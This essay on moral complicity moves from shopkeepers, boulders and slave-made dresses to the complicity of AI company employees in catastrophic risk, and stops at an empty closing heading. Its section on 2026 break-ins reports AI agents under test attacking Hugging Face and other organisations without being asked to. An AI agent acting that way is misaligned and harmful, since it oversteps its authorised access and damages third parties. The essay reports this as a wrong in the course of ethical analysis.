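Suppose the customer starts to explain why he wants the crowbar, and the shopkeeper says he would rather not hear. American courts treat some people like this as if they knew. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, a person is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that something is true and deliberately avoids finding out. A shopkeeper who was nearly sure that the customer was a burglar meets this test, but one who put the chance at one in five probably doesn't.

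Morally, it may matter why he stopped the customer. Perhaps he would have sold the crowbar whatever he heard, and wanted to be able to tell the police that he knew nothing. In that case, it is hard to see why he should get any credit for his ignorance. Or perhaps he needed the £20 and was afraid that he would feel obliged to refuse the sale if he heard more. He would then have more of a conscience, but he would still have deliberately avoided hearing something that might make him act on it.

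Lepora and Goodin can count both men as complicit because their conditions include culpable ignorance. Those conditions also seem to cover the shopkeeper who was watching football, if his inattention was culpable. Lepora and Goodin therefore require less than knowledge. Lawson, by contrast, does not count people as complicit if they merely ought to have known.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether someone knew or only should have known. The Lafarge defendants said they were unaware of the groups' terrorist activities, according to Justice Rapid Response's *French Cement-Maker Lafarge Found Guilty of Financing Terrorism in Syria*. The presiding judge answered that nobody could have been unaware of the Islamic State's atrocities. Taken alone, her remark could mean either that the defendants knew or that they had no excuse for not knowing. There was better evidence of what the company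 knew. As the Court of Cassation noted, the minutes of a September 2013 security meeting recorded that it was becoming hard to operate without negotiating with these "terrorist networks".

### One chance in five

The shopkeeper who thinks there is a one in five chance of a burglary has considered what the customer is up to, and he neither wants nor expects a burglary. He isn't an accomplice under Hand's test because he doesn't want the burglary, and that would be true even if he thought the chance were four in five. The knowledge standard also excludes him, since he thinks the man has probably just lost his keys. After *Jogee*, an English court could treat what he foresaw as weak evidence that he meant to help a burglar.

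German courts go further in principle. If a person recognises that a result may happen and reconciles himself to it, they count him as intending it in the weakest sense, and this can be enough for aiding a crime. But in everyday business, a seller who merely thinks his customer might commit a crime is normally not guilty of aiding it unless he can see that the customer is very likely to do so.

It is less clear what Lepora and Goodin should conclude. They accept contributions that only might matter, but their conditions seem to require the contributor to know that the other person is doing wrong, or to be at fault for not knowing. This works if the shopkeeper could have found out by asking. But if the customer hasn't yet decided whether to burgle the house, there is no settled plan for the shopkeeper to discover, so we can't accuse him of culpable ignorance, only of taking a chance with somebody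 else's house.

There is a strong reason to include people who only suspect that they are contributing to a wrong. Suppose a chemical supplier thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a customer will build a bomb and kill 100 people. The expected death toll is one (0.01 × 100). Yet under both the purpose and knowledge standards, she is no more an accomplice than a supplier who is certain that her customer is a gardener. If the customer does build the bomb, it seems wrong to say that she is less blameworthy than someone who knowingly sold a burglar a crowbar. A moral standard should take account of both how bad the possible wrong is and how likely the contributor thought it was.

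This risks making everyone in business complicit. Suppose a hardware chain sells 5,000 crowbars a year, and each has a one in a thousand chance of being used in a burglary. If the sales are independent, the chance that at least one is used this way is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3 per cent. The owner knows almost for certain that he will equip a burglar this year, but not which customer it will be. *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* suggest that an American court would not hold him liable, and that seems right.

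Recklessness means taking an unjustified risk, so we can explain why he differs from the shopkeeper without setting a fixed level of belief. The chain supplies about 4,995 lawful users for every five burglars. The shopkeeper had one customer and a one in five chance of a burglary, and he could easily have learned more by asking the man where he lived. A plausible answer might have made selling the crowbar reasonable, even though some doubt remained.

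Even on this wider standard, the shopkeeper is complicit in a burglary only if one takes place. If the customer really had locked himself out, the shopkeeper took the same risk but helped a man get into his own house. We can still criticise him for taking that risk, even at the time of the sale, before we know whether the customer is a burglar.

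## Is complicity a reason to refuse if refusing changes nothing?

Theories of complicity often explain why we may hold someone accountable for a wrong that would have happened without him, but leave open whether he had any reason to stay out of it. Such theories are more useful to a court judging a shopkeeper who sold a crowbar to a burglar than to the shopkeeper deciding whether to sell it.

### The ruined flower bed

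Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, uses another of Kutz's picnic examples to separate being accountable for a harm from having a reason not to take part. While one friend fetches the drinks from the car, the other ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket over it. Kutz thinks the friend at the car owes the gardener some response, perhaps an apology or help with the cost, because the picnic was hers too. She is accountable for the damage even though she did nothing she shouldn't have and had no reason to leave the drinks in the car.

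Kutz could reply that the friend didn't expect any damage, whereas an airman knows what his raid is for. Nefsky doubts that this difference is enough. The airman may also know that his own part won't change what happens to the city, so perhaps he too is accountable only in the faultless way that the friend is. He might want to avoid owing anyone an explanation, but that reason for refusing to fly is about him and has little to do with the people in the city.

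Someone who joins a raid under threat may also have had a reason to refuse, even though we may not blame him for giving in.

### Fifty people at a boulder

Wieland (2021), in *Participation and Degrees*, describes a boulder at the top of a cliff, above a town. It blocks somebody's sunlight, and he offers money to anyone who helps to push it over. Everyone at the top knows that the people below will die if it falls. Suppose that 40 people are enough to move it, that 50 are already pushing, and that Ruth is wondering whether to join them. A sceptic might argue as follows:

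1. A reason not to contribute to a harm depends on how much harm you would prevent by not contributing.
2. If you refuse, you will prevent none, because the boulder will fall anyway.
3. So the harm to the town gives you no reason to refuse.
4. If you refuse, you will only be keeping your own record clean.

George could use the same argument about the rival who wants his job. People who rely on it are often too confident about step 2, since even a small chance of saving a town matters far more than a day's pay. But suppose Ruth really is certain the boulder will fall.

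Step 4 implies that refusing would be a kind of vanity on Ruth's part. Gardner discusses a remark by Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that a courageous man may let a lie dominate the world, "but not through me". This can sound squeamish, as though the man cared more about his own part in the lie than about its victims. But Gardner points out that if he promises to submit a paper, only he can keep that promise, though other people may have just as much reason to care whether he does. Similarly, only Ruth can keep her own hands off the boulder, but a bystander might care about this as much as she does. So a reason to refuse need not be a reason to put her own record first, although Ruth still needs some ground for thinking she has a reason to refuse.

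### What Ruth owes the town

One reply denies step 1. Ruth's relation to the people below might give her a reason not to push, even if she can't prevent anything. Wieland argues that pushing would show that she is willing to be one of the people who together kill them, and is therefore indifferent to their deaths. On his view, her reason not to join gets stronger as the harm becomes more likely, so it is strongest when the boulder is certain to fall. Kagan's and Nefsky's accounts give her no reason to refuse in that case.

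But Ruth may not be indifferent. She could say that she is horrified by what is about to happen and would refuse if there were any chance of stopping it. To call her indifferent anyway, we seem to have to assume that the townspeople's deaths give her a reason not to push, which the sceptic denies. Nefsky raises a similar problem for appeals to virtue. If giving away your water would help nobody, she says, it doesn't seem generous to give it away or selfish to keep it. Wieland admits that he has no further argument for someone who sees nothing wrong with showing this willingness.

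Wieland also considers someone who stays away from a party during the pandemic while an outbreak is still avoidable, then goes once a livestream shows that it no longer is. He thinks going still displays indifference. But this guest seems to have shown more concern than one who went early, when one more guest might have caused the outbreak. Wieland can answer that the early guest had an additional reason to stay at home, because he might have made a difference.

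The reply is more convincing if Ruth loses nothing by refusing. Suppose she could earn the same money by picking apples and enjoy it just as much. If the sceptic is right, she might as well toss a coin to decide between pushing and picking apples. Hardly anyone would believe that, so she probably has some reason not to push, though the example doesn't show how strong that reason is.

### What Ruth owes the people who refused

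If ten other people at the top of the cliff have turned the money down, perhaps Ruth owes it to them to do the same. Someone who gives this reply can accept steps 1 to 3 but denies that refusing would serve only Ruth's own record. Nefsky discusses a version of this reply by the philosopher Garrett Cullity, who holds that when a group ought to prevent a harm, it is unfair to leave the work to others.

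Cullity's argument applies only once somebody else has refused. Nefsky also doubts that a useless act can be anyone's fair share. She imagines a group pushing a car uphill, including one man who is as weak as a two-year-old and can't make the task any easier for the others. Fairness might require him to do something useful if he could, but it is hard to see why it should require him to push. It is equally hard to see why fairness should require someone to refuse to push the boulder if refusing does nothing to protect the town.

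It might still seem unfair for Ruth to have money that the others gave up. She could correct that by pushing the boulder and then throwing her pay off the cliff, but the people who refused obviously didn't want her to do that.

### If everyone used the argument

All 50 people at the boulder can make the sceptic's argument. If any one of them stops, the other 49 are still more than enough to push it. So by this argument none of them has a reason to stop, even though the town would survive if 11 of them did. This looks like a good objection to step 1, because a principle about harm should not give every participant in a massacre the same excuse.

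The objection is stronger when we are assigning blame. *Who Is Responsible* describes a position on which, if a million people knowingly cause a death together, each is fully responsible for it, since "otherwise the crime disappears from accounting". Someone who thinks full responsibility goes too far can still agree that somebody must be responsible.

It is less clear that the objection gives Ruth a reason to refuse. The sceptic can agree that if the 50 people were deciding together, they should all stop. The sceptic's argument also no longer excuses them once ten have left, because each of the remaining 40 is then necessary. Until then, on this argument, nobody has a reason to be among the first ten unless leaving would encourage others to follow. That is a serious defect in a rule for guiding a group, but Ruth can't decide for the group, and she knows the others won't stop.

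Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle doesn't obviously help either. As Nefsky points out, we can imagine without contradiction that everyone follows the principle of not giving things up when giving them up would make no difference. Describing the principle as refusing to help people in need might produce a contradiction, but that description assumes that giving something up would help them.

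So Ruth's best reason for refusing comes from her relation to the people in the town.

### Customer one million and one

In *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, the philosopher Corey Katz (2023) asks how strong a reason to refuse complicity can be when someone contributes very little. In one of his cases, Aisha admires the dresses on a cart in a shopping mall, and the owner, Bob, tells her that his child slaves make them. In another, Carla finds similar dresses at a national chain called Big Box and learns online that child slaves made those too. Bob might notice if Aisha didn't buy a dress. Big Box won't notice Carla's decision, because it would reconsider the dresses only if fewer than 10,000 people bought them, and a million other people do.

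If complicity required making a difference, Aisha could avoid it by buying her slave-made dresses from Big Box, where her purchase would make no difference. Katz thinks Carla is complicit too, because her purchase contributes causally to what Big Box does. He compares her to one of 10,000 strangers who all stone a man at the same moment, when ten stones would have been enough to kill him. It is hard to believe that none of them caused his death.

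Katz supports this with the NESS test, which counts Carla's purchase as a cause, as it does each gift to the overfilled assassination fund. He also argues that her purchase is potentially essential in Lepora and Goodin's sense. That is much less plausible, because 990,001 of the other million customers would have to decide not to buy a dress before her purchase could make a difference.

Someone who takes a discarded dress from the bins behind the shop probably contributes nothing, and Katz thinks this is why we wouldn't call her a participant in what Big Box does.

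Carla is complicit, then, but only very slightly. Under Lepora and Goodin's formula, even a wrong as bad as slavery, multiplied by a minute contribution, gives her only a weak reason not to buy the dress. Katz points out that lighting a gas oven creates a very small risk of killing someone, and we don't usually think cooking is wrong. If Carla has a stronger reason not to buy the dress, it must come from something other than the outcome.

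Katz suggests that some of Carla's reasons to refuse concern Carla herself. Buying the dress conflicts with her belief that slavery is abhorrent, and if she gets used to making small contributions to wrongs, she may become willing to make large ones. The sceptic could say that the conflict with her beliefs affects only her record. But the danger to her character depends on harm she might do later, so it challenges the claim that refusing prevents nothing, without challenging the sceptic's step 1.

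Her other reasons concern the slaves, because she would be showing them too little regard. In a related case, Felix goes to a parade for a politician who has passed unjust laws against a group that his friend belongs to. Felix opposes the laws and only wants harmless fun. His friend is hurt, and Katz thinks his friend can fairly say that he could have shown more concern by staying at home. Katz describes this kind of disrespect as an offence, which is less serious than a clear moral wrong. He says much the same about a version of Carla who campaigns against sweatshops but still buys the dress. She already cares a great deal, but could show it a little more.

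### Taxpayers and shoppers

If so slight a contribution is enough for complicity, almost everyone is complicit in something. Taxpayers help pay for unjust wars, and most people who buy clothes or phones probably support some employer who mistreats workers. Accusing people of complicity may not mean much if the accusation applies to nearly everyone. According to *Complicity in Structural Injustice*, the political philosopher Iris Young thought it inappropriate and unhelpful to find people guilty for participating in unjust social structures. She preferred to say that they have a responsibility to change those structures.

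A defender of the charge can reply that most of these people are complicit only to a small degree, and that refusing would often be too great a burden. A taxpayer who refuses to pay may be prosecuted, and the government may take the money anyway. Shoppers usually have more choice. Katz supposes that Carla can buy an equally nice dress from a company that treats its workers well. If it costs the same, she should buy that one. If it costs three times as much, and she has a low income and needs a dress for her daughter's first day at school, she may buy the one from Big Box. If she can afford the more expensive dress but would have less to spend on enjoying herself, Katz leans towards saying that she should buy it. He acknowledges that even a small burden might outweigh such a tiny contribution to a wrong.

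Each of these judgments is sensible on its own, but the effort adds up. Suppose it takes Carla ten minutes to check how a product was made, and she buys 300 different products a year. Checking one is easy, but checking them all would take 50 hours. If we consider the total effort required of her, we should also consider her total contribution over the year, which is larger than her contribution from buying one dress. Perhaps she ought to check the worst industries and ignore the rest. The effort required can therefore limit how far the charge of complicity extends, but only if we assess her general habits as well as her separate purchases.

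Degree is a less reliable limit, because it works best for reasons that depend on how much someone contributes. On Wieland's account, Ruth's reason not to join is strongest when the boulder is certain to fall, however feebly she would push. Applied to taxes, this would give people the strongest reason of this kind not to pay for a war that was certain to happen. Wieland allows that other considerations matter, including how central a person is to the harm, but he doesn't say how to weigh them. Anyone who answers the sceptic by appealing to Ruth's attitude must therefore explain why the taxpayer's attitude is less objectionable.

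A plausible explanation is that someone who pays taxes under threat of prosecution, for schools and hospitals as well as for the war, reveals very little about how she regards the war's victims. Ruth reveals much more if she walks up to the boulder for a day's pay. The size of their contributions may have little to do with the difference.

### Pushing to save ten people

Suppose Ruth needs the money to save ten people elsewhere. Wieland thinks this probably outweighs her reason not to push. Lepora and Goodin would also allow that she might be right to push. But according to the abstract of *On complicity and compromise*, contributing to a wrong is "still wrong in itself" even when it is the only way to achieve a greater good.

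The town is no worse off because of Ruth, and ten people are alive who would otherwise have died, so it may seem odd that anything is still wrong here. Wieland agrees that she need not be indifferent to the townspeople, but says her participation is still somewhat problematic because she knowingly joins a group she should otherwise avoid. This doesn't explain much, since the sceptic doubts that merely belonging to the group matters.

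Ruth's reason not to push remains even when the greater good outweighs it. If she could earn the same amount by picking apples, she should do that instead, even though the town would still be destroyed. If she has earned enough to save the ten people before the boulder starts to move, she should stop pushing, and she can't carry on in order to buy herself a drink. If her reason had disappeared when it was outweighed, it couldn't count against pushing for the drink.

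Katz similarly concludes that Carla may be justified in buying the cheaper, slave-made dress if she gives what she saves to an effective charity, but that it would be better to give to the charity and avoid that dress as well. So even someone who is right to take part in a wrong has a reason to look for another way to achieve the same good.

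## Is building potentially catastrophic AI a collective wrong?

Unlike Ruth, who knows that the boulder will destroy the town, an engineer at an AI company doesn't know whether her work will ever hurt anyone, and she may expect it to save lives. Before we can call her complicit, we need to know what wrong she would be complicit in.

Critics accuse AI companies of exposing everyone to a chance of catastrophe without asking them, and of racing one another while admitting that a slower pace would be safer. They also point to particular failures, such as the 2026 incidents in which companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. A company could be guilty of one of these wrongs but not the others.

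### The break-ins

The incidents are the easiest to assess because they have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could attack computers. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to attack it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to an Anadolu Agency report (July 2026).

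Breaking into someone's computers wrongs the owner, even if the damage is slight. The companies didn't order these break-ins, so their fault would be that they negligently ran such tests without containing the agents. They would have an excuse if nobody could reasonably have foreseen what the agents would do, but that excuse gets weaker with each incident. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every company at the frontier should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

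Under Kutz's theory, the people who ran the test intended to do their part in a test, not in a break-in. They resemble the friend whose picnic ruined a flower bed, and probably owe Hugging Face some response. A causal theory also covers everyone whose work went into the agents. But neither theory makes anyone complicit in a catastrophe, since Amodei says that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

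### One chance in a thousand

In a 2023 poll of 2,778 researchers, more than a third saw at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to serious adverse outcomes, perhaps even human extinction, according to Ethics Unwrapped, an educational programme at the University of Texas. As reported, the wording covers a wide range of outcomes, and the poll predates the agents that broke into Hugging Face. More recently, an Anthropic researcher resigned, saying that the people building these systems believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, agreed and put the chance above 10 per cent within ten years, as Trent reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026).

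These are opinions that nobody can check against a record of past catastrophes. But the moral objection can hold even if the risk is far below 10 per cent. William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years before resigning, has proposed eight principles for people developing dangerous technology. One is that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. He thinks even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom is probably too high.

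Saunders wants developers to assess the risks and the benefits with equal rigour and let independent people review the result. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms wouldn't justify the risk, because the calculation might easily be wrong by more than that. Benefits ten times as large might be enough if the developers were confident that their calculation wasn't wrong by a factor of ten. As evidence of safety, he ranks an argument highly if scientists broadly accept it and tests support it. He ranks patching one dangerous behaviour without understanding its cause much lower, since nobody then knows how many similar problems remain.

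If a catastrophe would kill about eight billion people, a 1 in 1,000 chance of it amounts to about eight million expected deaths, and the benefits would have to be worth about 80 million lives to outweigh those deaths tenfold. If the chance were 10 per cent, the benefits would have to be worth about eight billion lives, equal to the entire world population.

The benefits of AI could be very large. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But a company that waits a year only postpones these benefits. About 60 million people die each year. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, because that would save 80 million lives in expectation. It is uncertain whether a year would achieve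 this, though Amodei believes an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

A favourable calculation wouldn't settle the matter, because the people in danger haven't agreed to the risk. A surgeon may not perform a dangerous operation on a competent patient who refuses it, even if it would probably prolong his life. On the other hand, nobody can obtain consent from eight billion people, and we allow drivers to endanger pedestrians without asking each one. But the risk from each driver is small, most people benefit from the roads, and the public has some say over the traffic laws. Saunders similarly says that developers should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can. At the very least, the decision should involve people without much money or power at stake.

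In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the risk of disaster from AI depends on how people build it, so developers are not rolling dice with fixed odds. He says the right choices can make the risk very small. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without explaining why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely.

Amodei is surely right that the risk depends on people's choices. The risk a driver poses also depends on how he drives, but he still has to be able to drive safely enough before he may take the car out. If the companies have made the risk tiny, they have a good excuse, but Saunders's principle puts the burden on them to show that they have.

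### The careful developer

The companies also argue that somebody will build AI anyway, and that it's better if careful people are among those at the frontier. Amodei says that Anthropic can reduce the risk from other companies' models as well as its own. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and its practices attract recruits whom rivals also want. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He adds that not building AI would leave it to authoritarian powers.

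If Amodei is right, Anthropic is somewhat like George, who slows weapons research by taking a job that a keener rival would otherwise fill. But George keeps his rival out of the job, whereas Anthropic's rivals carried on when it entered the industry, so it added another competitor. Amodei acknowledges that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but also accelerates the field.

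The defence therefore works only if the gain in safety outweighs the danger from the extra speed. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 10 per cent without Anthropic, and its example reduces this by three percentage points. The world is safer with Anthropic in it if the added competition raises the chance by two points, but more dangerous if it raises it by four. Nobody has measured either effect. Mowshowitz thinks it a bad bargain, because Anthropic leads its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and he regards even the best of those practices as badly inadequate. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can get others to improve their practices to some extent without being in the lead.

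Other critics doubt that a company with so much money at stake will remain careful. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) says he believes that Amodei is sincere, but that Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

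Eleven days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model, the most expensive stage of building it, until at least January. Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) that the delay was meant to address safety and security concerns. UA.News adds that no incident caused it and that smaller-scale research is continuing. Karpf couldn't have taken the delay into account in September. It is some evidence that Anthropic will give up speed for safety, but it doesn't answer his complaint that the company is still regulating itself.

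The least careful company can't use this defence, and it may not realise that it is the least careful. If the defence succeeds for a careful company, its staff may be helping to reduce the danger. Lepora and Goodin could still say that the staff's work is pro tanto wrong if the company is joining in reckless conduct, but justified by its good effects.

### Racing while asking to slow down

Saunders defines a company as racing if it does something that would be bad for other people and justifies this by saying that the world is better off if it wins than if a rival does. He thinks that anyone at a Western AI company who believes slower development would be better, all else equal, works for a company that is racing.

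Saunders thinks racing is sometimes justified. Someone could justifiably have joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler from getting the atomic bomb first, but should have quit once Hitler was no longer likely to build one. A company that races should therefore decide in advance when it would stop, find out how close its competitors are, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. It should also compare the harm of losing with the danger of the race. Saunders fears an authoritarian state with dangerous AI, but he is more afraid that China and the West will both speed up and neglect safety.

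The companies have said publicly that the pace is too fast. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei argued that they must slow the rate at which they improve their models, citing the Hugging Face incident and the fact that AI had begun to help build its successors. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with employee-level access, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits, and that governments seek agreements with countries such as China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the essay. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing down (Fortune, 2026).

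Reactions to the plan were mixed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to accept evaluators too, while the investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express. Karpf objected that supervisors inside banks work only because the government requires them. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

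After these statements, the heads of the companies can hardly say they didn't know speed was dangerous. It is less clear what they should have concluded earlier. Altman and Amodei both signed a 2023 statement that treated extinction from AI as a risk comparable to nuclear war. But Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Someone who accepts this could say the race became wrong only once slowing down would have been useful.

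The remaining excuse is that no company can safely slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither competed. American companies and politicians fear that China would take the lead if they slowed down alone.

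This excuse combines a moral reason with a commercial one. A company has a moral reason to keep going if slowing down would let a more reckless developer take the lead, but if it would only lose customers, its reason is like Ruth's pay for the day. Mint reports in *‘People must remain in control of future’* that OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies aren't at a competitive disadvantage. Such standards would remove a temptation to race, but that temptation is a weak excuse for endangering everybody.

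The companies can also talk to one another, unlike the two people in Regan's case. But antitrust law might prevent them from coordinating a pause, as Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Amodei suggests limited exemptions, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, while Altman says the companies needn't wait for an exemption before they begin.

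Both companies have slowed down alone. Besides Anthropic's delay, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). So a company can slow down for a while before the others agree. But the moral version of the excuse depends on whether slowing down alone makes the world safer, and these cases don't prove that it does.

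### One company or a whole industry?

An AI company is a group in Kutz's sense, because its employees intend to do their parts in building and selling its models. They don't aim to endanger anyone, just as the payroll clerk doesn't aim to pollute a river. But while the plating firm could have kept plating metal without dumping, an AI company can't train a dangerous model without running the risk that comes with it. If that risk is unjustified, its employees take part in imposing it by doing what they intend to do together, so Kutz has a stronger case against them than against the clerk.

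Kutz has more difficulty treating the industry as a group. If each company intends to win, no outcome satisfies all their intentions, so they fail his overlap test. OpenAI says it wants many companies to succeed, and perhaps its rivals could share that aim. Even then, each would be pursuing its own success rather than doing its part in something the industry does. They would be like the fishing crews who ruin a fishery without acting as a group. Kutz can hold each company accountable for the danger it creates, but his Complicity Principle doesn't make anyone accountable for the race as a whole.

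On Salomone-Sehr's account, the answer is similar, because no common plan explains what the rivals do. That could change if they agree on limits. Oddly, if the agreement were still too reckless, it would make them complicit in a joint wrong for the first time.

Causal theories can apply even if the companies share no purpose. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 per cent. If one company stops, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99^9, or about 8.6 per cent. The company therefore makes a difference by stopping, unlike an airman whose bombs were surplus, and a reduction of nearly one percentage point is enormous when eight billion lives are at stake. The reduction would shrink or disappear if the company's engineers and customers moved to its rivals and made them more dangerous.

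One company can also add to the risk from a rival's models by releasing a better product, which may lead the rival to cut short its safety tests. If the rival's model then causes a disaster, the first company may be among the causes, even though the rival could have refused to hurry. Kaiserman could say that the first company is only partly responsible, because the rival had a reasonable alternative.

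An employee can be complicit in her own company's recklessness without sharing responsibility for every other company's. How much she contributes depends partly on her job.

### If the catastrophe never comes

Nobody can be complicit in a catastrophe that never happens, just as the shopkeeper could not be complicit in a burglary that never took place. If the catastrophe is the only wrong in question, nobody is complicit yet.

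But exposing people to a risk can be a wrong too. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and she never finds out. He has no injury to compensate her for, but he has clearly treated her life as something he was free to gamble with. A friend who lent him the revolver, knowing what he planned, is complicit in that gamble. Similarly, if a company imposes an unjustified risk of catastrophe, its employees can be complicit in imposing it, even if the catastrophe never happens.

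Kutz can say that the people who built potentially catastrophic AI took part in a gamble together, and a causal theorist can say that their work helped create the danger. If the catastrophe happened, some of them would also be accountable for the deaths.

This depends on judging the risk by the evidence people had when they acted. Saunders gives the example of scientists on the Manhattan Project who feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He could accept the first test if the evidence that this wouldn't happen was overwhelming, but he thinks going ahead on much weaker evidence would have been wrong, even though the atmosphere didn't ignite. By the same reasoning, an AI company that builds a model without good evidence that it's safe can't defend itself afterwards by pointing out that nobody died.

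Many employees work on models that couldn't cause a catastrophe but may lead to models that could. Whether these employees are helping to impose a serious risk depends partly on what their company does next. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November, OpenAI defends both continuing to build AI and limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

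If a company stops in time, its employees will have helped it approach a danger that it never imposed on anyone. But employees can rely on a company's promise to stop only if the company can recognise when to do so, and Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic would. If the company failed to recognise this and humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to ask its employees for an explanation, so people who want one have to ask while the danger is still only a risk.

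## How complicit are different employees of an AI company?

Suppose an AI company is about to do wrong. It plans to train a powerful new model and release it ahead of its rivals without good evidence that it is safe. That would expose everyone to an unjustified risk of catastrophe. Six people who work on or around the model might wonder how complicit they are.

The lead researcher decides how large the model will be, what data it learns from and how it is trained. An engineer gets the training to run on far more chips than before. A safety researcher tests the model and trains it to refuse dangerous requests, and the company won't release it until she has finished. An evaluator from another organisation also tests it and writes a report, but can't stop the release. A recruiter persuades engineers to join the company. A cook who works for a catering firm makes lunch in the office.

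The table grades the employees on most of Lepora and Goodin's dimensions and adds knowledge, which they treat as part of responsibility. Shared purpose here means wanting the company to release this model before its rivals release theirs, since the company doesn't want a catastrophe.

| | Centrality | Proximity | Irreversibility | Planning role | Knowledge | Shared purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
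| Lead researcher | High: few others could set the plan | Medium: training, testing and a decision to release still follow | Medium: changing the plan midway wastes a costly run | High: writes the plan | High: sees the results and hears the warnings | High: wants to beat the rivals |
| Engineer | Low: others could do the work, perhaps more slowly | Medium: testing and a decision to release still follow | Medium: later training runs will reuse her methods | Low: adapts a plan that others wrote | High: sees how capable the model is becoming | Medium: wants the run to succeed, mostly because the work is interesting |
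| Safety researcher | High: no release without her work | High: one decision away from release | Low: the executives can still hold the model back | Medium: helps to choose the tests | High: knows best what the tests missed | Low: wants a safer model, even if it comes out later |
| Outside evaluator | Low: the company could release without her report | High: reports just before release | Low: the company can still act on her warnings | Low: plans her own tests but not the release | Medium: sees what the company lets her see | Very low: gets the same fee whatever she finds |
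| Recruiter | Low: most posts attract many applicants | Low: her recruits make their own choices | Low: recruits can refuse work or leave | Low: fills posts that others define | Medium: hears the public warnings but not the test results | Medium: has to make the company's aims attractive |
| Cook | Almost none: staff could eat elsewhere | Low: helps only through other people's work | None: lunch commits nobody to anything | None: plans only the menu | Low: knows what is in the news | None: works for the caterer |

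These are rough judgments about invented people, and different facts would change them. For example, if the law required an outside report before any release, the evaluator would be as central as the safety researcher.

### Where the theories disagree

Lepora and Goodin would probably find the lead researcher the most blameworthy. They might not grade her complicity at all, because if setting the plan is part of imposing the risk, she is a co-principal and bears full responsibility along with the executives. The safety researcher and the engineer are harder to rank. The safety researcher is more central and closer to the release, but the engineer wants the release more, and their formula gives no reliable way to weigh these differences against each other. The recruiter and the evaluator rank lower, and the cook ranks last.

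Kutz might move the recruiter up, because her job resembles that of the vice-president who sold land mines. A recruiter has to persuade people that building this model is worth several years of their lives, while the engineer can do her job well by thinking only about chips. Kommersant's *Anthropic пишет алгоритм успеха* reports that Anthropic judges applicants more on their willingness to share its mission than on their experience, so a recruiter there can hardly treat the mission as irrelevant to her job.

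The cook is a harder case for Kutz's account. She does her part in the caterer's business and need not intend anything about AI models. But if the AI company employed her directly, she would seem to be a peripheral participant in what it does, even though her work would be the same.

On a purely causal view, what these people want doesn't matter. Under the NESS test, the lead researcher, the engineer and the safety researcher are all causes of the release, and the recruiter may be one through the people she hired, but the test doesn't rank them. Kaiserman's measure would give larger shares to people the company would struggle to replace, which puts the safety researcher near the top, next to the lead researcher. The evaluator isn't a cause at all if the executives never opened her report and it reassured nobody else.

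The accounts differ most about the safety researcher, because Lepora and Goodin count her aims heavily in her favour, while her aims are irrelevant on the causal view.

### Scarce leaders and plentiful applicants

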